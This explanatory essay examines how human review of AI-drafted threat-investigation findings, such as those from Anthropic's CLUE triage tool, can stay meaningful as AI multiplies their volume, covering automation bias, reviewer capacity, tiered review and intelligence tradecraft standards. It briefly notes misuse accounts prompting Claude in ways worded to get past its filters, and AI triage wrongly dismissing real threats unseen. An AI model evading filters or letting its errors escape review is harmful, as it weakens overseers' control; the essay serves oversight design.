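# Keeping human checks meaningful when AI speeds up threat investigations a hundredfold

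## How AI carries out threat investigations and what people are asked to approve

A threat investigation establishes whether accounts or events are part of harmful activity, what connects them and who is behind them. Social media platforms investigate networks of fake accounts. Security teams investigate alerts that may indicate an intruder in their company's systems. AI companies investigate customers who use their models to run scams, write propaganda or break into computers. For a long time people did nearly all of this by hand, moving between logs, databases and public sources. Language models now do much of the searching, sorting and summarising, and also draft conclusions.

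People are asked to approve findings. Each finding consists of a verdict on an account or event, or a judgment about who is behind it, together with the evidence. Based on an approved finding, a company may ban a customer, pass a name to the authorities or publish a report that accuses a firm or a government.

### From first signal to public report

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Threat Intelligence team that looks for misuse of Claude. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists six stages of the team's work: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. The last stage covers what the team passes on to governments, partners and the public.

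Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an influence operation, a covert effort to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. The operation had about 70 websites posing as independent local newsrooms, 70 matching accounts on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts that spread and commented on the articles. A single Claude account produced the text.

Detection means picking up a first signal. Anthropic's investigators found this account while looking into influence operations in the region. On 11 September 2025 the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, which was one sign of coordination. Sometimes the signal comes from outside. A tip from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, about repeat offenders on its own platform led Anthropic to an account that was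 producing fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics in batches of 50.

AI plays a large part in detection. Classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into categories, check users' requests and Claude's replies for harmful content. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes two other methods for large volumes of conversations. In hierarchical summarisation, a model summarises individual conversations and then summarises the summaries. Clio, an internal tool, looks for patterns across many conversations. Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats* describes a group of accounts that asked Claude for search-engine keywords, in prompts worded to get past the normal filters. Asking for keywords is not necessarily harmful, and the network was discovered only through Clio.

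In the investigation stage, the team works out what the actor did and how. The 70 sites shared one hosting deployment, and someone in France had registered their domains within ten weeks in mid-2025. Every prompt specified the same rigid output format. The operator had Claude rewrite one news story in opposite political directions for different audiences, and the journalists named in the bylines did not exist. The network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, far more than an investigator can read.

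Attribution is a judgment about which person, group, company or state is behind an operation. Anthropic traced the sites to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. It could not confirm which customers had paid for the articles, and it found no evidence that any government directed them. In the Kenyan case, it never identified the operator.

Disrupting an operation usually means banning its accounts, and Anthropic banned both the account and the organisation. Strengthening means using the findings to improve defences. The team built new detection methods based on the operation's habits and gave other companies the identifier that links the sites. If investigators have misread an account, this step can also spread their mistake to the classifiers used to judge other customers and to the lists other companies act on.

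These stages overlap in practice. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an operation against roughly 30 organisations, which the company attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September and spent the next ten days mapping its extent, using Claude "extensively" to analyse the data. During those ten days, the team also banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with authorities. It therefore had to make several of the most important decisions before anyone knew the full extent of the operation.

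### CLUE, an AI investigator for security alerts

The best-described case of AI carrying out investigations is CLUE, short for "Claude Looks Up Evidence", a tool built by the engineers who defend Anthropic's own systems (Anthropic, 2026). CLUE handles internal security alerts, such as a failed login, an unusual request to a server or a changed setting. It does not handle customers' misuse of Claude, so its figures are a guide to that work only by analogy.

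Its first part does triage, the initial sorting of alerts into those to pursue and those to dismiss. An alert alone reveals little, because a failed login may be an attack or a forgotten password. Before any analyst sees the alert, Claude gathers context from the company's Slack messages, internal documents, code repositories and data warehouses. It can check whether a team had discussed planned maintenance, how the system normally behaves, and what the software is for. It then labels the alert as a false positive, a true positive, malicious or expected behaviour, and adds a confidence score to help analysts decide where to look first.

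The second part answers questions. An analyst types a request in plain English, and one instance of Claude, the orchestrator, splits the work among sub-agents that query the logs in parallel, then combines their findings into a summary. An average session involves 25 tool calls, meaning separate uses of an outside system, and nearly 11 database queries. In a demonstration, the team asked whether, over the past two months, three contractors had opened documents they should not have seen. Jackie Bow, the team's technical lead, estimated that answering this manually would take half a day or more. CLUE took minutes and returned a summary, recommendations and a list of every query it had run.

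The team considered scripting each step of an investigation in advance and decided against it. Given a goal and a set of tools, Claude often took routes that the engineers would not have prescribed, and some of these turned up context they would have missed. As a result, Claude may investigate the same alert differently on different days. Anthropic counts this as an advantage, since a second route sometimes finds what the first one missed. But a reviewer who sees the label "expected behaviour" can't assume that Claude ran any fixed list of checks. To learn what Claude examined, the reviewer has to open the transcript, which the system keeps for every investigation.

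Anthropic reports that CLUE correlates evidence across systems in three to four minutes, a task that used to take hours. Over 30 days the tool ran roughly 12,000 queries and 27,000 tool calls, work that the company estimates would have taken people 1,870 hours. It says CLUE is 5 to 10 times faster than manual triage. It also reports that the share of alerts that turn out to be false positives has fallen from about a third before CLUE to 7%.

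The last figure describes only false alarms, which a triage tool can reduce by dismissing more alerts, including some that deserved attention. A dismissal closes a case as harmless, and usually nobody looks at it again. Judging the tool therefore also requires knowing how many real threats it labelled harmless. Anthropic acknowledges this gap, writing that accuracy is "harder to quantify than speed". The team reviews CLUE's labels and tracks disagreements, but it is still working out how to measure how often Claude catches something that analysts would have missed, and how often the reverse happens.

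### What "a hundredfold" describes

Other companies have published speed figures too. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024) reported that the company's own AI tools had let it complete investigations in days instead of weeks or months. In October, Axios' *OpenAI report details election interference efforts, hoaxes* (2024) reported OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo as saying that some analytical steps now took minutes instead of days, and that AI had led the company to some operations. OpenAI's later descriptions are more general. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the work "AI-powered", and at a forum event in October 2025 OpenAI said it used a mix of its own technology and traditional methods.

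Ramsey and Chakravarty (2026), in *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents*, report that Google's triage agent has investigated over 5 million alerts, the largest recent figure by volume. They also report that it cuts a typical 30-minute analysis to 60 seconds, a thirtyfold speedup. At 30 minutes each, 5 million alerts would have taken people 2.5 million hours.

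Cutting an eight-hour working day to about five minutes is a hundredfold speedup. That figure fairly describes the steps Nimmo had in mind and CLUE's quickest work, but not whole investigations. Anthropic's espionage case took ten days even with Claude analysing the data.

The CLUE figures may indicate where the rest of the time goes. At 25 tool calls a session, 27,000 calls make about 1,080 sessions, so 1,870 hours of manual work comes to about 100 minutes per session. If the machine needs three to four minutes, it is around 30 times faster. Yet Anthropic puts the saving at 5 to 10 times, which would mean each session takes 10 to 20 minutes. People could plausibly spend the difference reading the result, asking follow-up questions and deciding what to do, though Anthropic gives no breakdown and the figures may not all refer to the same sessions.

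Much of the work that AI now does was previously left undone. Before CLUE, Anthropic's analysts didn't have time to examine weaker signals. Now every alert gets a first look, and batch processing covers thousands of signals that people would once have ignored. An estimate of hours saved therefore includes some hours that people would never have spent. The number of findings grows, but people have roughly the same number of hours to read them. None of the speed figures measures whether the findings are right.

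### Four kinds of claim in one finding

A finding usually reaches the reviewer as one summary with one recommendation. Inside it are claims of four kinds, which the case of the 70 websites illustrates:

- Claims about records: what the logs, messages and public pages contain. One account asked for articles in a fixed format, and the sites ran on one deployment.
- Claims about rules: whether an account broke the platform's rules. Producing fake local news for hidden clients did.
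- Claims about links: whether accounts or sites belong together. The 70 outlets were one network.
- Claims about identity: who runs the operation. The answer was LKM Company, on behalf of customers unknown.

A claim about a record can be wrong because a query missed something or a summary misstated what the query returned. These errors are the easiest to settle because the reviewer can open the record. But an accurate record may contain a false statement. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam whose operators' messages to ChatGPT suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. The messages were real, but OpenAI could not verify the sums. Some apparent records are also fabricated. In 2024 a widely shared post seemed to show Russian trolls who had forgotten to pay for their access to OpenAI's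 model, but Nimmo told Axios that the company's models had not generated it.

Whether an account broke the rules depends on purpose and context, so a reviewer can agree with every quoted line and still reach the wrong verdict. A reviewer could clear a guilty account by believing its stated purpose. The Malaysian election-manipulation platform that Anthropic shut down, for example, presented itself as a tool against disinformation. A reviewer could also blame customers whose access was stolen. One hacktivist, a politically motivated hacker, ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials a customer's software uses to reach a model. The logs would correctly show attack requests sent with those customers' keys, even though someone else sent them.

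Models also have biases in such judgments. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) surveys the use of language models in platform safety, including to summarise evidence for human reviewers and draft explanations of decisions. It cites a 2025 comparison in which some models labelled too little text as abusive and others too much. Each model erred in the same direction across several datasets, so its errors do not cancel out over many cases.

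Claims that accounts are linked rest on shared features, which vary greatly in strength as evidence. A shared deployment identifier is strong evidence. Similar wording or the same commercial VPN, a service that masks a user's location, is weaker, because unrelated people use the same tools and copy the same templates. A mistaken link can also bring in every account connected through it. Even a sound link does not establish wrongdoing. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a Russian freelance team that was building software for a swarm of attack drones, but eight of the nine had done only ordinary freelance work.

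Identity is the hardest of the four, partly because operators try to conceal it with VPNs, foreign phone numbers and borrowed names. OpenAI investigated a small set of accounts that drafted emails in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy. The users wrote their prompts in simplified Chinese characters, which are typical of the mainland but not of Hong Kong, and were active mostly during mainland business hours. OpenAI concluded that the accounts "likely" originated in China. For two scam networks, it wrote that the activity "very likely" came from Cambodia.

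Whoever benefits from an operation did not necessarily run it. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news favouring the Awami League, which is out of power, and Anthropic found no proof that the party had directed or funded this person. Anthropic's confidence in its other attributions varies widely. The company linked one operation to officials of the United Arab Emirates with high confidence, but had only low confidence that the person behind another was a contractor for Chinese state security.

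Evidence can support some of the four claims without supporting the others, so the decisions that rest on them can be made separately. Anthropic could ban the Kenyan account without knowing who ran it, because the ban depended only on the records and the rules. A public accusation also requires knowing who ran the account. A reviewer who must approve all the claims with one button may accept a guess about identity because the evidence about the records is solid.

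### Automation bias

That risk grows when a machine has written the summary. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss what the machine failed to flag (an error of omission). Psychologists have tested both kinds of error in experiments.

A person makes an error of commission by acting on wrong advice. Suppose an AI investigator identifies a network of 70 fake news sites but also includes a genuine local paper that uses the same hosting company. The other 70 sites check out and the summary reads well, so the reviewer approves a ban on all 71. Evidence against the link was available, but the reviewer didn't look for it because the AI had already given an answer.

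In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no warning came. For example, an intruder logs in during a night of planned maintenance, the triage tool finds the maintenance notice and labels the login as expected behaviour, and the analyst moves on to alerts with higher scores. Tiredness caused similar misses before AI. Bow told Anthropic that a person can look at only so many alerts in a day before their attention to each begins to drop. Machine triage relieves that strain, but it also determines which cases people see. Google's agent can also help automate the closing of alerts. A wrong dismissal produces no finding and never enters the queue, so reviewers have no chance to reject it as they could a bad finding.

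## Deciding how much human time each finding gets

A reviewer can catch a wrong finding only by opening the evidence behind it, which takes time. When AI produces more findings than a team's reviewers can check, the team must decide which to check carefully, which to check quickly and which not to check.

### The capacity constraint

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on how institutions can cope with a flood of AI-written submissions, expresses the constraint as V × L ≤ C. V is the number of items that need review in a given period, L is the reviewer time each item needs for a check of the required depth, and C is the available reviewer time. When V × L exceeds C, some items go unreviewed or each gets a less thorough review.

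An invented example team has 150 reviewer hours a week, or about four full-time people. Before AI, each investigation took 10 hours, 8 to gather the evidence and 2 to judge what it showed, so the team produced 15 findings a week. With AI gathering the evidence, it produces 1,470, 98 times as many. If the reviewers divide their time evenly, each finding gets about 6 minutes. If they still spend 2 hours on each check, they can check 75 findings, about 5% of the total, and the other 1,395 get no check.

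In six minutes, a reviewer can read a summary and perhaps open one or two records. Looking at all 25 tool calls in an average CLUE session would leave about 15 seconds for each.

The number of errors that get through depends on the number of findings, the share that are wrong and the share of wrong ones that reviewers miss. If 5% of findings are wrong and a two-hour check catches 80% of those, the example team lets through about one error every seven weeks at 15 findings a week. If a six-minute check catches only 40%, the team lets through 44 errors every week at 1,470 findings a week. It also catches 29 a week, so its reviewers would have plenty of evidence that they were doing their job. Naito points out that institutions adjust only to the errors they observe. These percentages are invented, but with a hundred times as many findings, many more errors would get through even if reviewers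 caught the same share as before.

### Why a search a hundred times faster gives a gain of about five

Let p be the share of the original work that AI speeds up, and s the factor by which it does so. If an investigation used to take one unit of time, the untouched part still takes 1 − p, and the accelerated part now takes p/s. The overall gain is the old time divided by the new:

gain = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

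Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a program gains from extra processors. For the example team, p is 0.8, because gathering took 8 of the 10 hours, and s is 100, so the gain is 1/(0.2 + 0.008), or 4.8. Gathering falls from 8 hours to about 5 minutes, but judging still takes 2 hours, so the whole investigation takes about 2 hours and 5 minutes. A search a thousand times faster would raise the gain only to 4.98, and no search speed could raise it above 5.

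The team can pass that limit only by also shortening the judging, which is sometimes legitimate. If AI laid out the evidence so clearly that a reviewer could judge it as accurately in 30 minutes as in two hours, the team could properly check 300 findings a week, 20 times its old output. But it would have to show that accuracy had held up. A team that simply lets the time per finding fall to six minutes doesn't know how much accuracy it has lost.

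Anthropic reports that CLUE gives a 5 to 10 times saving over manual triage, which is in the range the formula would predict. If the machine's time is negligible, a fivefold gain means that people still do 20% of the old work, and a tenfold gain means 10%. The gain for attributions is probably smaller, because they usually take more judgment than security alerts.

### What happened elsewhere when time per case shrank

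Patent examination offers the best evidence, because the US patent office gives examiners fewer hours per application each time it promotes them. Frakes and Wasserman followed nearly 9,000 examiners through about 1.16 million applications in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017). Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, and each promotion cuts the allowance by roughly 10 to 15%. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, a junior examiner (GS-7) gets 45.1 hours per application and a senior one (GS-14) gets 23.4.

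As the hours roughly halved, an examiner's grant rate rose by 10 to 19 percentage points, depending on how the analysis adjusted for experience. The average grant rate across all examiners was 68%. Examiners with less time also searched less for earlier inventions and less often rejected applications as obvious, a rejection that is especially slow to prepare. The additional patents seem to have been weaker, since the European and Japanese offices, which spend more on each application, were less likely to grant patents on the same inventions.

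The study compares each examiner with their own earlier record, and supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group. The rise therefore can't come from lenient examiners winning promotion or senior ones getting easier cases. The top promotions also end colleagues' review of an examiner's decisions, which might itself make the examiner more lenient. But grant rates also rose with the lower promotions, which left that review in place.

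The errors also leaned toward granting patents. US law presumes that an application deserves a patent unless the examiner sets out reasons against it, so an examiner who runs out of time has to grant it. A review queue for AI findings has a similar bias if approving a finding takes one click and rejecting it takes a written explanation. A team can reverse this bias by holding back each finding until someone has finished checking it. The patent study covers a cut of about half in examination time, which is much smaller than the example team's 95% cut from two hours to six minutes.

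Pressure on reviewers can also reduce their number. The US patent office had a backlog of 838,000 applications in January 2025 and has since been trying to shrink it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned in *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* (2026) that this effort put examination quality and examiner retention at risk. According to MLex's *GAO says USPTO backlog reduction efforts threaten quality, examiner retention*, the auditors found that heavier workloads may have caused more examiners to leave. In the constraint, this means C falls just when V × L is highest.

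Two other cases involve much shorter reviews, and the organisations dispute both accounts. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system at the US health insurer Cigna that flags claims in which the diagnosis does not match the test or treatment. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors used it to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work, whereas even six minutes per claim would have taken 30,000 hours. Former employees said that doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one said that a batch of 50 took 10 seconds.

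Cigna called the reporting riddled with errors. It says PxDx is simple code-matching software without AI, covers about 50 low-cost procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims it reviews. Cigna also says the review takes place after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and that a doctor can appeal a denied claim or resubmit it with a corrected code. It says its medical directors do review claims whose codes don't match, but gave no figure for how long they spend. Patients sued in California. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the judge found some claims came too late and three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. The two sides were still taking depositions on the remaining claims in August 2026, and under their *Joint Stipulation* (2026) they will argue until March 2027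 over whether the case can proceed as a class action.

The second case concerns Lavender, a system that Israel's military reportedly used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation based on intelligence officers' accounts. According to Longreads (2024), one source spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was male, and described the human role as that of a "rubber stamp". Fortune (2024) adds that the list reportedly held as many as 37,000 people at one point and that officers knew the system was only 90% accurate. If that means one in ten people listed was not a militant, the list included about 3,700 non-militants. Checking all 37,000 people would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or 74,000 hours at two hours each.

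Abraham's sources are anonymous, and Fortune could not verify their accounts. The IDF, Israel's military, denies using AI to identify militants. It says the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that IDF directives require analysts to examine each target independently. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that if the checks lasted under a minute, the likely cause was a mix of automation bias, pressure to approve many targets and analysts' fatigue.

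The patent study is much stronger evidence than either of these, and none of the three measured how often people miss errors in threat findings. Still, both disputes depend partly on how long reviewers spent, which an organisation can easily record. A directive that requires independent examination does not show how long anyone spent on it. If the example team logs how long each reviewer had the evidence open and which records they looked at, it can answer such a charge or find out that it is true.

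### Tiers based on harm and reversibility

Armed forces face the same shortage of time with far more at stake. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a September 2026 hearing told the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) argues that Western militaries cannot keep their present standard of oversight while AI selects targets at machine speed. He thinks they should redesign oversight and agree now on which judgments must stay human. He distinguishes whether a strike would be lawful, which involves applying established rules, from whether it would be wise, which no fixed rule can settle.

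A practical way to decide how much human time each finding gets is to sort findings by what the company intends to do with them. The two most important questions are how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it.

An internal lead suggests that colleagues look further, so a wrong one wastes some of their time. Wrongly banning one account does more harm, especially to a business that depends on the service, but the company can restore access. A referral to the authorities is harder to take back, because the company does not control what the police do with a name. A ban on a whole network should be treated like a referral, because one mistaken link can shut out many innocent customers. A public attribution accuses a person, firm or government, and a correction may never reach those who read the accusation.

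The example team could divide its 150 hours as follows:

| Intended action | Findings a week | Findings checked | Time per check | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public attribution | 5 | 5 | 8 hours | 40 |
| Referral to authorities or network ban | 40 | 40 | 1.5 hours | 60 |
| Single-account ban or internal lead | 1,425 | 200 | 12 minutes | 40 |
| Audits of past decisions, including dismissals | – | – | – | 10 |

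The five attributions take more than a quarter of the human time, though they make up a third of one percent of the findings. Each gets four times as long as the team used to spend judging a case. The referrals and network bans each get about half an hour less than the old two hours. Restoring that half-hour would take another 20 hours a week, enough for 100 short checks. Whether it's worth doing depends on how many errors the extra time would catch, which the audits are partly meant to measure.

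In twelve minutes, a reviewer can open the main records and see whether they support the alleged rule violation. That may be enough for many single-account bans, but it is rarely enough to judge who is behind an account. If the company later wants to name the operator in a public report, the finding first moves up a tier and gets the longer check.

If the AI investigator assigns the tier, a mistake can deprive a serious finding of the human review it needs. Naito proposes estimating the burden of a submission from features that anyone can count, so that nobody has to judge its content first. The example team could similarly count the accounts affected and check whether any name will be shared outside the company. It would have to count linked accounts together, because otherwise the AI could present a ban on a network of 70 accounts as 70 separate bans. A change to the classifiers applied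 to all customers, or to a list shared with other companies, also belongs in a higher tier, because it repeats the same judgment many times.

A decision is reversible in practice only if the person affected finds out about it, can object and gets an answer. People could appeal Cigna's denials, but the company estimated that only 5% would, according to an internal document that ProPublica obtained. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose $350 blood test Cigna refused to cover, won only after an outside review, seven months after the test. Appeals also take staff time. If all 1,225 unchecked findings in the bottom tier were bans and 5% led to appeals, hearing them at 12 minutes each would take another 12 hours a week. The table has no spare hours, so the team would have to give up about 60 of its 200 short checks.

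### Slowing down, sampling, hiring and acting without review

Tiers are one of several ways to work within the limits on reviewers' time. The most cautious way is to slow the output to what reviewers can check. The example team would then accept 75 findings a week and spend two hours on each. It would know that a person had judged everything it acted on, and it would still have five times its old output. But it would miss many real operations that the AI could have found.

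A cap is easier to impose here than in the fields Naito considers, such as patents and peer review, where outsiders decide how much to submit. A company controls how many findings its own AI investigator produces, even though it can't control how many attackers it has. Naito would also let some submissions past the cap, for instance after a wait, and acknowledges that waiting raises ethical problems. In a simulation with assumed values, this kind of design delayed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening supervision alone.

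Hiring enough reviewers would preserve both the depth and volume of review. Spending two hours on each of 1,470 findings would take 2,940 hours a week, which would require about 78 reviewers instead of four. A large platform could afford that if it thought the findings were worth it, but it might have to keep hiring. Naito shows that if the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. A few more people could still help considerably in a tiered system, where two extra full-time reviewers could do about 375 more short checks a week.

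Random sampling is useful mainly for estimating how often the AI is wrong. If the team gave its two-hour check to 75 findings chosen at random, it could make that estimate, with some uncertainty because the sample is small, but it would prevent very few of the errors. If 5% of findings were wrong, there would be about 74 errors a week, and the sample would contain about four of them on average. Sampling also gives a public accusation the same 5% chance of review as an internal lead. The example team therefore needs some sampling within its tiers, but can't rely on it as the main safeguard. The team would be wise to choose some of the 200 short checks at random and the rest by likely harm, because a reviewer who sees only the cases that the AI marked as doubtful will never catch the mistakes it made with high confidence.

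The remaining choice is to let some actions go ahead without human review and say so openly. Security teams already leave much of their work undone. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026), a SANS Institute paper on security operations centres, reports that companies face more than 3,000 alerts a day and that in many organisations nearly half go uninvestigated. If an AI judged those alerts without human review, it would be doing work that nobody does now.

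But an innocent customer doesn't lose their account when an alert goes unread, so the comparison justifies unreviewed leads more easily than unreviewed bans. Automated air defences, which Summers mentions as the closest military precedent, complete an engagement without human intervention, but only within narrow limits that people set beforehand. A company could treat bans the same way, for example by letting the AI suspend new accounts that send a known scam script but requiring a person to approve any ban on an established business. When the AI suspends an account, the notice to the customer should state that the decision was automatic. Putting a reviewer's name on a decision that nobody reviewed misleads the customer and makes the reviewer answerable for a judgment they never made.

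Most teams will do best by combining full human checks in the upper tiers, a cap on how many findings can enter those tiers, and automatic action, labeled as automatic, on a limited class of reversible cases. The worst arrangement is to send all 1,470 findings to the same four people and record every one as reviewed.

### When waiting harms victims

Careful review can also harm victims, because a scammer can go on taking people's money and an intruder can go on copying files while a finding waits for a reviewer. A company that insists on two hours per case may protect a few wrongly suspected customers but allow harm to many more people.

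The strength of this objection depends on the action. Acting at once is better when the chance that the finding is right, multiplied by the harm that speed prevents, exceeds the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the harm of acting wrongly. Suppose an account has a 90% chance of belonging to a scammer who takes $2,000 a day from victims, and a day's suspension would cost an honest customer $500. Suspending the account at once prevents an expected loss of $1,800 at an expected cost of $50, so the company should suspend it now and check later.

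A public attribution, by contrast, can usually wait for more review. Once the company has banned the accounts and warned the targets, naming the operator a week earlier protects few additional people, while a false accusation may do lasting damage. In its espionage case, Anthropic also banned the accounts and sent warnings before it made the attribution public. In general, the case for speed is strongest where a mistake is easiest to undo, which is also where the tiers allow the least review.

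Referrals are harder because delay and error can both do permanent harm. If messages suggest that someone is about to be attacked, the authorities need to know quickly, but the person named may be innocent. Most of the delay comes from waiting in the queue, so moving urgent cases to the front saves more time than shortening the check. A 90-minute check delays a referral by only 90 minutes if it starts immediately, but by days if it has to wait behind a week's queue. If 90 minutes is too long, the company can pass on what the records contain, state that it has not confirmed who wrote the messages, and finish the check afterwards.

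If the company promises to review every provisional suspension within three days, it can suspend only as many accounts as its reviewers can check in that time. At 200 short checks a week, the example team could review about 85 accounts in any three days. If the company suspends more than that, some suspensions will either lapse, letting scammers return, or become permanent bans that nobody has reviewed.

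## Setting the standard a finding must meet: the US intelligence rules

A reviewer with 12 minutes for a finding can spend most of that time working out which log entry supports each sentence, which statements are guesses and what else might explain the evidence. If the finding already states these things, the reviewer can use the time to check them. US intelligence agencies have had common written rules since 2007 on what an analysis must contain, and a company can adapt these rules to AI-drafted findings.

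### Where the rules came from and whom they bind

The rules followed two failures. US intelligence agencies did not prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in October 2002 they produced a joint assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction that proved badly wrong. Congress responded with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. It required the new Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, to make someone responsible for the objectivity, sourcing and reasoning of finished reports. In June 2007 ODNI issued Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203).

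The current version is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as ICD 203, with later amendments. A December 2022 amendment made the analytic ombuds, who hears analysts' complaints of bias or political pressure, independent within the office. Another requires agencies to train their analysts in the standards every year. According to a summary on ODNI's public site, the director last approved the standards in June 2023, and ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included them in April 2026.

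ICD 203 binds the US intelligence agencies and any other government body that the president or the director designates. It does not cover purely law enforcement information. It also does not bind Anthropic, OpenAI or any other company, so a company that adopts it can change whatever doesn't suit its work.

### The four standards that matter most

ICD 203 lists nine standards of "tradecraft", the agencies' word for sound analytic method. The standards on sources, uncertainty, assumptions and alternatives apply most directly to AI-assisted findings.

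The standard on sources requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods. Relevant points include how old and complete the information is, the source's motives and whether someone may have planted the information. For example, the romance scammers had reasons to exaggerate when they described their earnings.

A companion directive, ODNI's ICD 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, sets the rules for citations. An analyst must cite a source wherever a judgment, an alternative or a confidence level depends on one. The citation must identify the source precisely enough for a reader to retrieve it, and it should point to the most original version. An AI-assisted finding would therefore cite the log entry itself, not another model's summary of it. If a source may change or disappear, such as a web page, the agency must keep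 a record of it for at least a year. In an emergency, an agency can send out a report with incomplete sourcing but must reissue it with full sourcing within 30 days. A company could apply the same rule to urgent referrals.

The standard on uncertainty asks for two things: the likelihood of what the analyst is claiming and the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgment. For likelihood, analysts must use one of two sets of seven terms:

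| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The percentages make it easier to see how many mistakes to expect when a team acts on a rating. Suppose it suspends 100 accounts that it rates as "likely" to belong to scammers. If its estimates are sound, 20 to 45 of those accounts belong to innocent customers. At "very likely", the number falls to between 5 and 20.

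Analysts who state a confidence level must not put it in the same sentence as a degree of likelihood. One reader could take "We have high confidence that the account is likely fraudulent" to mean a 60% chance of fraud, and another a 95% chance. Using two sentences avoids this confusion: "The account is likely fraudulent. Our confidence in this judgment is high, because payment records and victims' reports agree."

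Analysts must also keep information, assumptions and judgments apart. ICD 203 defines assumptions as suppositions that frame or support an argument, and judgments as conclusions drawn from information, analysis and assumptions. For example, a log entry showing that a customer connected through a VPN is information. The claim that the customer wanted to hide is a judgment, and the claim that the account's owner was at the keyboard is an assumption. When an argument depends on an assumption, the analyst must state it and explain what follows if it is false. In the case of the hacktivist's stolen API keys, the natural assumption that the keys' owners had sent the requests was false.

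The standard on alternatives requires analysts to identify and assess other plausible explanations, especially when a major judgment is very uncertain. They should also name indicators, which are possible observations that would make an alternative more or less likely. ICD 203 leaves the choice of technique to the analyst.

The other five standards require analysis to be relevant to the reader's decision, argue clearly and logically, explain any change from earlier judgments, be accurate, and include visual material where it helps. For example, if a company cleared an account in March and wants to ban it in June, the finding should explain what is new. Under the accuracy standard, analysts should not avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong, so an AI investigator could not meet it by rating every case a "roughly even chance".

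### Official guidance on AI

ICD 203 does not mention AI. The most specific official guidance on AI is in ICS 206-01, a standard on citing public and commercial information. It took effect in December 2024, and ODNI (2025) posted it on its public site the following March. Federal News Network reported that the standard covers how analysts should cite AI-generated reporting and AI services, including generative systems. According to a summary by Pangea Research, a citation must give enough detail for a reader to judge what the tool contributed, since a different model version or prompt can produce a different answer.

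ODNI's separate directive on AI, *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, leaves analytic bias to ICD 203 and its implementing guidance, so agencies have to rely mainly on the general standards as they adopt AI. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in an April speech that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He also described planned AI "coworkers" that would help draft key judgments and compare drafts against the tradecraft standards. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that the standards should also cover the data fed to an AI, the prompts and the reasons for choosing a model.

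### A form for AI-assisted findings

ICD 203 was written for reports that people compose and colleagues edit. The example team needs something shorter that it can require 1,470 times a week. It could make the AI investigator complete this form before any finding enters the review queue:

| Field | What the AI investigator enters | Rule behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Each claim in its own sentence, with the action that depends on it | Clear argument |
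| Records | For each claim, the original record's identifier, its exact words or values, and any reason to doubt them | Sources, ICD 206 |
| Searches | Queries run, including those that found nothing, and required queries not run | Sources and methods |
| Tool | Model version and instructions | ICS 206-01 |
| Assumptions | Anything the claim needs that no record shows, and what follows if it is false | Assumptions kept apart |
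| Rival explanation | The best competing explanation and the evidence for and against it | Alternatives |
| Likelihood | One of the seven terms for each judgment | Uncertainty |
| Confidence | High, moderate or low, with reasons, in a separate sentence | Uncertainty |
| What would change the judgment | A record or event that someone could look for | Alternatives, uncertainty |

Ordinary software can check part of the form before a person sees it. It can test whether each identifier leads to a real record and whether the quoted words appear there, and return the finding if either test fails. This catches invented citations without taking up the reviewer's time. The reviewer can then spend that time judging whether each record supports the claim attached to it, which the software can't establish.

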